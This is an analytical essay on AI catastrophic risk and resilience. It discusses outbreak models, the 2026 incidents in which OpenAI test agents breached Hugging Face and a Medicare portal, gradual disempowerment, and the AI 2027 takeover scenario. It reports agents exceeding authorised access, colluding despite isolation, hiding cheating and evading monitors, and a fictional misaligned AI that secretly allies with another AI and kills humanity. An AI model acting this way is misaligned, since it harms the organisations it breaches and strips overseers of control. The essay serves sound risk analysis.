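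For AI, the levee is probably the closer comparison. If good defences make AI agents seem safe, hospitals and power companies may connect more of their systems to them, and a failure that gets past the defences would then do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a safeguard that AI must earn trust on less important decisions first. But a levee also earns trust by stopping ordinary floods, and that record is little evidence of how it will perform in an extraordinary one. This is only an analogy, and studies of floods and fires can't establish how often the same thing happens with AI.

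### The chain to extinction

A measure can also affect the path from a catastrophe to extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide that path into three steps:

P(extinction) = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe causes human extinction. They call the defences at the three steps prevention, response and resilience. Their "resilience" covers only humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe, so it is much narrower than societal resilience.

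With invented values of 0.1 for c, 0.2 for g and 0.05 for e, the probability of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves it to 0.05 per cent, but lowering c by 0.01 reduces the risk by a tenth, while lowering e by 0.01 reduces it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people could halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and almost impossible to reduce, so they would work on deflecting the asteroid and securing food supplies.

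By this reasoning, a measure that only makes catastrophes less likely to start would reduce the risk of extinction by the same proportion, even if it did nothing for survivors. This requires g and e to stay the same when c falls. The formula holds in every case because g and e are conditional probabilities, but a change in c can change them.

DNA screening that stopped only clumsy attackers would have this effect. If it prevented every catastrophe that would have stayed local and no others, c would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, but g would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the risk would still be 0.1 per cent. A measure reduces the risk of extinction by the same proportion as c only if it stops catastrophes that would spread as often as those that would stay local.

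Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have not considered such interactions, but they give an example that could go either way. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread, lowering g, but raise e by delaying research on a treatment that would make the disease survivable. The restrictions might also make it harder for a hostile group to release a second pathogen. One measure can also help at several steps, and if it halved both g and e, the risk would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

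Separate events can also interact. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after an attack on another airport forced flights to divert. The diverted planes crowded the airport so much that aircraft could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes. The attack itself did less harm, but it disabled the safeguard that would have prevented the collision.

The three factors are hardest to separate when a person or an AI is trying to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk, and note that such an attacker could anticipate survival plans and respond to them. An AI capable of starting the catastrophe would probably also be better at spreading it and finding survivors, so c, g and e would tend to be high together. An isolated refuge might halve e for a virus that travels with its carriers, but barely change e for an attacker that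 searched for the refuge.

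## Whether catastrophes grow from small incidents

Premise 3 is that extreme events do not grow out of lesser ones that resilience would stop. This is false for catastrophes, such as pandemics, that responders have a good chance of stopping while they are still small. It is true for catastrophes that are large from the start or whose early stage nobody notices in time.

### The reproduction number

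Epidemiologists model the early spread of a disease as a branching process, in which each case causes some number of new cases. The average of that number is the reproduction number, R. The same model works for a computer worm, with infected machines as the cases, and would work for an AI program that copied itself between computers.

Luck matters a great deal while cases are few. Suppose R is 2 and the number of people each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. The first patient then has a 13.5 per cent chance of infecting nobody. The chain can also end later, if the people this patient infects pass the disease to nobody. Let q be the probability that a chain started by one patient eventually dies out. Every new case must then start a chain that dies out too, which gives

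q = e^(R(q − 1)).

For R = 2, an outbreak that begins with one patient has about a 20 per cent chance (q ≈ 0.203) of ending on its own. If ten people catch the disease separately, all ten chains of infection have to die out, and the chance of that is about one in eight million. Lowering R to 1.5 would about double the chance with one initial patient, to 42 per cent, but with ten it would still be only about one in 6,000.

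When R is below 1, every chain dies out. The first case causes R others on average, those cause R², and so on, so the expected size of the outbreak is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R). That is 10 cases when R is 0.9 and 2 when R is 0.5. As R falls, large outbreaks become rarer much faster than the average size shrinks. The table shows this for outbreaks that begin with one case in a population so large that they never run out of people to infect.

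| R | Average number of cases | Chance of more than 100 cases | Chance of more than 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | No limit | 8% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 70 billion | Practically zero |

When each case causes one new case on average (R = 1), outbreak sizes follow a heavy tail with α = 0.5. At R = 0.9, small outbreaks are nearly as common, but the probability of a large one falls exponentially with its size. Cutting transmission by a tenth makes an outbreak of more than 1,000 cases about 2,500 times rarer. Halving every loss in a Pareto distribution leaves its tail exponent unchanged, whereas lowering R below 1 replaces a heavy tail with a thin one. This is the best formal reason to think resilience can change the tail itself.

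Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042 ends in this way. If the 60 per cent of people who follow the protocol pass the virus to nobody, R falls to 40 per cent of its previous value. Filtered air would first have to bring R below 2.5 for the protocol to push it below 1.

The model leaves out several things that matter. If a few patients infect many people while most infect nobody, more chains of infection end by chance. Under the geometric distribution, a common model of uneven spread, an outbreak that starts from one case at R = 2 dies out half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The disease can also keep growing in a city where R is 1.3 even if the national average is 0.9. The expected size of an outbreak is proportional to the number of separate introductions, so a simultaneous release that infected 1,000 people would cause about 10,000 cases even at R = 0.9.

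### SARS and COVID-19

How many people an outbreak kills depends heavily on whether responders can push R below 1 early. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) reached Asia, Australia, Europe and North America in the first half of 2003 but killed fewer than 800 people, according to *Avian Influenza*, a paper on the threat from bird flu. COVID-19, which is caused by a related virus, killed millions.

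The main difference between SARS and COVID-19 was when patients became infectious. People with SARS were most infectious seven to ten days after their symptoms began, according to the systematic review *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*. Health workers could therefore find and isolate them before they infected many others. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt ill.

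After SARS, the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser and colleagues examined isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their contacts, two basic measures for a disease with no vaccine or treatment. According to *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, they identified three quantities that matter for control: R before any control measures, the average time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms.

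The share of transmission that happens before symptoms can determine whether isolating patients stops an outbreak. Suppose two diseases both start with R = 3, but 10 per cent of transmission happens before symptoms for one and 40 per cent for the other. If health workers isolated every patient as soon as symptoms appeared, R would fall to 0.3 for the first disease and 1.2 for the second, so the second outbreak would keep growing even though nobody with symptoms infected anyone. If isolation stopped only 80 per cent of the transmission after symptoms, the figures would be 0.84 and 1.56. The first disease would still be under control, but only narrowly, so even a virus like SARS needs a thorough response.

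*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* reaches the same conclusion from early pandemic data. When R and the share of spread from people with few symptoms are both high, measures aimed only at people with symptoms cannot control the outbreak. As hospitals isolated patients more effectively, a growing share of remaining infections probably came from people with few symptoms, whom such measures miss.

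Testing people without symptoms gets round this problem, but the margin for error is small. *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing* modelled a scheme in which people need certificates based on recent tests. It found a sharp boundary between minor transmission and a major epidemic, determined by how long certificates stayed valid and how long tests took. Even with no transmission before symptoms, a certificate could remain valid for about two weeks at most.

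Measures against spread can also move it elsewhere. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* reports on 1,178 infected people and their 15,648 contacts in the Chinese province of Hunan. The risk of infection per contact was highest within households, where it rose further when officials enforced strict distancing. Contact tracing worked against smallpox and SARS but not against the British epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, according to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*.

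The world failed to stop COVID-19 early, but New Zealand and Taiwan kept cases near zero for much of 2020, largely by closing their borders and quarantining arrivals. SARS was easier to contain in 2003 because it spread mainly after symptoms appeared, whereas someone designing a pathogen to kill as many people as possible would want one that spreads before symptoms. Defences that work without knowing who is ill, such as clean indoor air, are therefore more likely to work against an engineered pandemic than the isolation and contact tracing that stopped SARS.

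### Computer worms

A worm's R is the number of machines each infected machine would reach before somebody cleaned it, multiplied by the share of those machines that are still vulnerable. If R is 20 when no machines are patched, owners have to patch more than 95 per cent of them to bring it below 1. In general, the share patched has to exceed 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before any patching.

In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes, although Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier. People could not have traced and isolated infected machines in that time. Automatic updates later raised the share of machines patched before an outbreak without requiring every owner to act, but they did not reach everyone. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months before,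 and it slowed partly because a researcher happened to register a web address that switched it off.

Health authorities contained SARS after it had started to spread, but the defence against a fast worm has to be in place before it spreads. Patching can still keep R below 1 and so prevent a catastrophe, which contradicts premise 3. But if AI agents find flaws that no patch covers and attack many organisations before anyone can respond, neither patching beforehand nor responding afterwards will work well.

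### Accidents without a small stage

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it in little over an hour, but that was too late for those machines. The fault did not spread from one computer to another, so there was no reproduction number (R) to reduce. A defect in a widely used AI model could also cause many failures at once without spreading between systems.

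Preventing smaller accidents might do nothing to stop a dragon king, an outlier that arises through a different mechanism. But if smaller accidents had the same causes as a large one, they could still help people find and fix those causes, even though the smaller accidents would never have grown into a catastrophe.

Safety managers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many companies concluded that reducing minor accidents would also reduce serious ones.

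Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are missing. A more important objection is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Suppose a factory has 1,000 minor injuries a year, 950 from slips and cuts and 50 from a gas system that could also explode. Eliminating every slip and cut would reduce minor injuries by 95 per cent but leave the chance of an explosion unchanged.

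In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that the industrial processes at its American refineries were safe.

Some evidence does support Heinrich's idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore examined records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and reported in 2018 that sites with a higher number of less severe incidents were more likely to have a fatal accident later. This is a correlation, and it may exist because badly run mines have more accidents of every size. It supports using minor incidents to find dangerous sites, but it doesn't prove that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths.

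For AI, this means that an incident's relevance to catastrophic risk depends on its cause. A fall in voice-cloning fraud is almost no evidence about the risk of loss of control. An agent that gets round a restriction to finish its task is more informative, because the same behaviour in a more capable system could do far more damage.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, argue that any path to extinction by a rogue AI would pass visible checkpoints, so humanity would know in advance if the danger became credible. They consider extinction very unlikely, though not impossible, and don't think preventing it should be a global priority.

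Their argument starts from three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. An AI that competed with people for resources would first need to manage without human labour. People now mine the metals, build the chip factories and run the power stations that AI depends on. Automating all of this would take a long time, especially because robotics lags behind software, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. To kill large numbers of people directly, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments could refuse to build autonomous ones. An AI might change the climate through an enormous growth in data centres, but people have to build those too.

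Richards and colleagues consider the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend tackling today's manipulation by teaching people about AI and developing defensive tools, much as companies do against phishing. This is a sensible response to scammers, but there is no evidence that it would work against a system far more persuasive than any scammer.

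The argument about dependence is the most convincing part of the essay. An AI that wanted to survive and understood its situation would have a reason not to kill the people who kept it running. It would have to wait until machines could replace them, and whole industries are hard to automate in secret. But an AI that did not value its own survival, or overestimated its ability to cope alone, might act sooner. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might too, because people who want an apocalypse don't need an automated economy to survive it.

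A visible step may also fail to work as a warning. Companies would automate warehouses and mines one at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, and Richards and colleagues do not say at what level of automation governments should stop. According to a Breakthrough Journal essay that is sceptical of extinction scenarios, militaries are already developing AI-powered autonomous weapons. These need not be weapons of mass destruction, so they don't meet the essay's condition for alarm. But they show that governments can knowingly approach a dangerous step and continue.

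Governments also need time to respond after they notice a warning, and they would have little if AI sped up its own development, as the AI Futures Project expects. Two incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on how quickly organisations notice warning signs.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to an independent investigation reported in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been communicating despite measures to keep them isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

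The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four days: two of reconnaissance, a quiet day and then a day of intense activity, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained it before OpenAI contacted the company. Hugging Face took three days to notice the agents in its network and many hours to expel them, and staff then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to a Cloud Security Alliance report described in Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*.

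In ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 says the agents went from a first foothold to full control of a group of machines in under 13 hours. A three-day response is therefore too slow if the intruder wants to do something irreversible. The damage stayed moderate partly because the agents were looking for the answers to their test. A response fast enough to stop the theft of test answers might be too slow to protect a power grid.

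The 700 agents do not fit the branching model well either. OpenAI was already running them, and they joined an attack in progress rather than starting as one agent that infected others. The number of available agents limited the size of the attack, and responders had no long chain of successive cases to interrupt.

The other incident began earlier and took far longer to discover. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

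| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |

Most of the delay came before anyone had recorded the incident, and most of the rest came before OpenAI told the agency. The agency took the portal offline about four days after its staff saw the email, when it rated the impact as low. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

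The Medicare access happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only in a review prompted by that attack. A smaller incident had come first, much as the checkpoints argument would suggest, but nobody recognised it in time to act on it. If OpenAI had noticed the access in June, it might have tightened its testing before July, though it is impossible to know whether that would have prevented the larger attack.

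Both organisations learned from what happened. Hugging Face now sends serious alerts to its responders within minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). During the investigation, safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked some of its requests because they contained real attack data, so it analysed more than 17,000 logged events with an open-weight model on its own machines. It advised other defenders to have one ready. OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring of models in training and later alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported. The drop from an 83-day delay to 48 hours suggests a real improvement, although OpenAI was under parliamentary scrutiny and had every reason to be quick.

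The incidents are weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The essay in Breakthrough Journal compares tests of new models to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find its faults, and argues that people have extrapolated too far from the results. OpenAI had deliberately disabled the standard safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The essay is right that the attack is little evidence about the products people use every day. But a dangerous system would exist inside a company before the public could use it, so failures in testing matter for loss of control even if no released product behaves that way.

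The incidents also came to light because the agents left evidence. According to Newsbeast, those at Hugging Face were careless, repeated actions they had already completed and hid their tracks badly. Detecting them took three days, and a more careful intruder could stay hidden for longer. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and it could find more incidents even if no agent has become more dangerous.

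A drop in incidents would be just as hard to interpret. According to Breakthrough Journal, training had rewarded the models for cheating that went undetected, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. With better monitoring, future models could learn not to cheat, or learn to avoid the monitors. Either would reduce reported incidents, but only the first would make a catastrophe less likely.

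## Whether many moderate harms can add up to a catastrophe

A society could contain every outbreak and cyberattack early and still get worse at containing the next one. Each emergency might exhaust hospital staff, add to public debt and make people trust officials less. Premise 3 would also be false if many separate harms, none of which grew, left a society too weak to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

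### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, enormous event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

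She describes the process in four steps. A disturbance starts in one place, such as an error in a single AI system, and spreads to other systems that rely on it. Feedback then makes it worse. In one of her examples, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Finally, the system reaches a threshold beyond which even a small disturbance can tip it into collapse. Society may partly recover after each disruption, but it is more fragile each time.

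Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

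The scenario shows how damage could spread from one system to another, but an attack on that scale would be a disaster for any society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed.

### How the last shock becomes fatal

A simpler example isolates their contribution. Suppose a society has a recovery capacity C. It recovers from any shock no larger than C and collapses for good after a larger one. C starts at 100. Every year brings a shock of size 40, which uses up a tenth of the remaining capacity. Just before shock number n, the capacity is

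C = 100 × 0.9^(n−1).

| Shock | Size of shock | Capacity just before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 100 | Recovery |
| 4th | 40 | 72.9 | Recovery |
| 7th | 40 | 53.1 | Recovery |
| 9th | 40 | 43.0 | Recovery |
| 10th | 40 | 38.7 | Collapse |

The tenth shock is no larger than the first. After nine recoveries out of nine, most observers would probably have called the society resilient.

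Now suppose the society rebuilds some capacity each year. If it rebuilds 3 points, it collapses at the twentieth shock instead of the tenth. If it rebuilds 5, its capacity before each shock never falls below 50, and it never collapses. It needs to rebuild at least 4 points a year to avoid collapse, because a shock removes 4 points from a society with a capacity of 40. Making shocks rarer can also prevent collapse. A society that rebuilds only 3 points a year but has a shock every second year gains 6 points between shocks, which keeps its capacity before each shock above 60.

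Real shocks vary in size. If they follow a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α of 1.5, the chance that a shock exceeds the society's capacity C is C^(−1.5). That is 0.1 per cent when C is 100 and 0.8 per cent when C is 25. Losing three-quarters of its capacity therefore makes the society eight times as likely to collapse at the next shock, even though the shocks are no worse. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three-factor chain, this means a catastrophe is more likely to become global or to end in extinction when society is weaker.

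All of this depends on shocks reducing capacity. They can also increase it, as when Hugging Face sped up its alerts after the 2026 attack. If a society gained more capacity by learning from each shock than it lost, a long series of moderate harms would make it safer.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives reasons in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) to expect the damage to outweigh the learning, at least in bad scenarios. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much greater than the sum of the parts, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. He assumes a fairly familiar world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI has limitless ambitions.

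The harms on his list include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. Some make each other worse directly. Hackers might steal the knowledge needed to build a weapon, for example, and people whom inequality has alienated may be easier to deceive. But Bales puts more weight on four ways in which AI harms could reduce a society's general ability to respond:

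- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest. People who feel shut out of the elite may try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Dealing with one harm uses up money, staff and attention. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity to spare for anything else.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
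- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

Two events can cause more harm together than the sum of what each would cause alone. In an invented example, a cyberattack and a disease outbreak would each cause 10 units of harm on their own. If the attack closes hospitals during the outbreak, the outbreak causes 40, and the total is 50 instead of 20. Stopping the attack then prevents 40 units of harm, four times what the attack would have caused on its own. An evaluation that counted only the direct harm from cyberattacks would undervalue the defence.

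Bales sees three routes from there to existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control of everyone else. AI systems could end up making most of the important decisions, with nobody able to change course. Or AI could seize power, which would take less skill if society had already handed over much of its authority and could no longer organise a response. Accumulative and decisive risks can therefore overlap, because moderate harms could make a sudden takeover more likely to succeed.

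He claims only that the model is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits and sets aside the possibility that AI will strengthen cyber defence more than attack. He also acknowledges that one harm can reduce another, since dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation.

### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe without an attack or a final shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people. Wages account for about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

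If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Companies would have less reason to meet the needs of people who no longer earned much. Governments that taxed AI profits might become like some oil states, which can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Culture could change too, because AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that destroyed its followers, whereas in the past such an ideology tended to die out with them.

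Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area would cause losses in others, because companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Competition would make this process hard to stop, since a firm or country that kept people in charge could lose to one that did not. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on disempowerment, describes how the process might begin before AI can replace people completely. Teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the assistants had distorted their users' judgement. A growing share of important work would then reflect values that people do not hold.

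In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say over the future. In the worse one, they cannot afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and resources. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence permanent, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either.

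### How likely the slow path is

If moderate harms can add up to a catastrophe, repairing them also reduces catastrophic risk, so the critics cannot leave that risk to prevention alone. Kasirzadeh divides the work by how a catastrophe would happen instead of by the size of the harm. For decisive risks she recommends central oversight of advanced AI, and for accumulative risks a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings.

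How much this matters depends on how likely the slow path is, and nobody has estimated that from data. Kulveit and colleagues quote a personal judgement by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Kasirzadeh writes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, but even if she is right, it doesn't follow that they are equally likely.

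People have survived the collapse of many civilisations, which is some reassurance. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier societies were not so closely connected, and that Covid quickly became a global emergency. But the world economy also recovered quickly, with total output back above its 2019 level by 2021. Connections between countries spread help as well as harm, so an accumulative catastrophe would have to damage that help too.

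Experts disagree about whether a slow decline could be reversed. At a RAND event, Benjamin Boudreaux compared AI to climate change. He thought it could be a slow-moving catastrophe that erodes institutions and people's control over their lives, and he considered the risk existential. Jonathan Welburn, on the same panel, feared a concentration of wealth and power that could do harm for generations, but thought humanity would eventually recover. Nidhi Kalra agreed with Welburn, arguing that humans are an extremely resilient species.

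In a more detailed objection, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts of gradual catastrophe include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or freedoms tend to organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Governments will also regulate AI in different ways, so some countries may keep people in charge for longer. Jedlička expects conflict and reversals to make a smooth slide into catastrophe unlikely, though he does not rule it out.

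His examples are better evidence that people would notice than that they would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make protest less effective, because police with good enough systems could predict unrest and stop it early. Violent conflict over AI would itself be a shock that used up recovery capacity.

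If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, a sudden catastrophe might come before moderate harms had time to add up to one. But to keep premise 3, the critics have to show that accumulated damage adds little to the risk of catastrophe by any route, including a takeover that a stronger society could have stopped. Nobody has shown whether this is true.

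### Whether resilience would catch a slow decline

Resilience programmes usually respond to shocks, such as power cuts or outbreaks, where officials can see that something is wrong and have a normal state to restore. With gradual disempowerment, they might have neither a clear warning nor a normal state to restore. In the milder version, people lose influence while the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, so many of the usual indicators would get better.

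*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders have already given up their authority.

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to watch for the change. Governments could track AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. But nobody knows at what level these measures should cause alarm. It is also hard to separate helpful uses of AI from harmful ones. A hospital that lets AI read scans may be giving doctors more time for patients, or it may be losing the only staff who could tell when the AI was wrong.

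Officials could still apply Bernardi and colleagues' cycle of identifying a risk, responding and measuring the effect, but they would have to decide in advance that losing influence counts as a harm, even when living standards are rising.

### When adaptation deepens dependence

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work to counter gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the AI, in how society adopts it and whether people's needs are met. Societal resilience includes this kind of work, but some adaptation could make the problem worse.

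Suppose a worker earns £40,000 a year and pays £10,000 in tax. AI takes over the job, and the government replaces the lost income with a tax-free payment of £30,000 a year. The worker has as much to spend as before, so a measure of household income would show a full recovery. But the government used to receive £10,000 a year from this person and now pays out £30,000. If this happened to most workers, they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The policy deals with people's loss of economic power by making them rely on the government to keep acting in their interests.

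The payments would not necessarily make people lose their political power. Pensioners depend on the state and still have a lot of influence because they vote. Norway has earned large sums from oil and remains a democracy. But most pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so neither case shows what would happen in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

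Defence could also make organisations dependent on AI. If AI agents attack faster than people can respond, defenders will have to let their own AI act without waiting for approval. Each decision to hand over more control may be sensible, and refusing could leave a hospital or bank exposed. After many such decisions, the organisation might be unable to run its own security without AI.

Measures that help people do without AI avoid this difficulty. The manual backups for infrastructure that Jackson recommends would help after a cyberattack and preserve a way to take back control. Continuing to train people in work that AI normally does would do both as well. These measures cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, and a company that pays for them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and warn that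 if only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

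## Whether defences would hold against a hostile superintelligence

The most extreme test of premise 2, that resilience loses its effect as severity grows, is a superintelligence that sets out to kill everyone and can anticipate what people will do to stop it. Nobody has data on such an attack, so the argument relies on hypothetical scenarios. In July 2025, Buterin examined one widely read scenario, granted most of the events leading up to the attack, and argued that the attack itself might fail.

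### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story that members of the AI Futures Project wrote after about 25 tabletop exercises. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By autumn its staff have evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

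Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals. Agent-5 makes a secret deal with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. In 2029 the two design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will keep the peace. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

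According to the scenario, people probably had their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about thirty months before the attack. The dispute with Buterin is largely about what people could still have done during those thirty months.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and thinks his arguments grow stronger the more time there is. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

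He relies mainly on measures that work against any pathogen. He estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, and that telling infected people immediately, so they stay home, would cut it another threefold. Even crudely strengthening the immune system in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Together these would lower the reproduction number, R, about eighteenfold. Sensors that read known and unknown genetic sequences from the environment would also make it hard for a pathogen to spread worldwide unnoticed.

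Buterin estimates that the measures together would cut R by a factor of 10 to 20, and says this would stop even measles. Epidemiologists usually put the R of measles at 12 to 18 in a population with no immunity. An eighteenfold cut would bring that to 1 or less, but a tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. The estimate also assumes that the measures are in place everywhere. If they covered only the settings where 80 per cent of transmission happens, R would fall about fourfold, so a measles R of 15 would drop to 3.7.

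If the measures did push R below 1, the attacker would lose most of the benefit of contagion. At R = 0.5, each person infected directly would lead to only one further case on average over the whole chain of transmission, so an attacker would have to reach about half of humanity directly to infect everyone. A superintelligence with enough drones might manage that, but the attack would be much larger and harder to hide than a release in a dozen cities.

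Buterin also imagines wearable devices that make and inject protection against a new infection in real time, which he thinks a world that had cured ageing would probably have. He concedes that his biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary ones), but he thinks neither could deliver a sudden, complete victory. He expects an all-out biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous for people, whatever they do.

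He argues that defences need not ensure victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might decide not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part. Suppose such an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and its present position at 80. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent, so defences that lower the chance from 99 to 70 per cent would deter it. They would not deter an AI that expected people to shut it down soon and valued its position at 20. An AI can also wait until its chances improve, as Consensus-1 does in the scenario.

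### Hacking and persuasion

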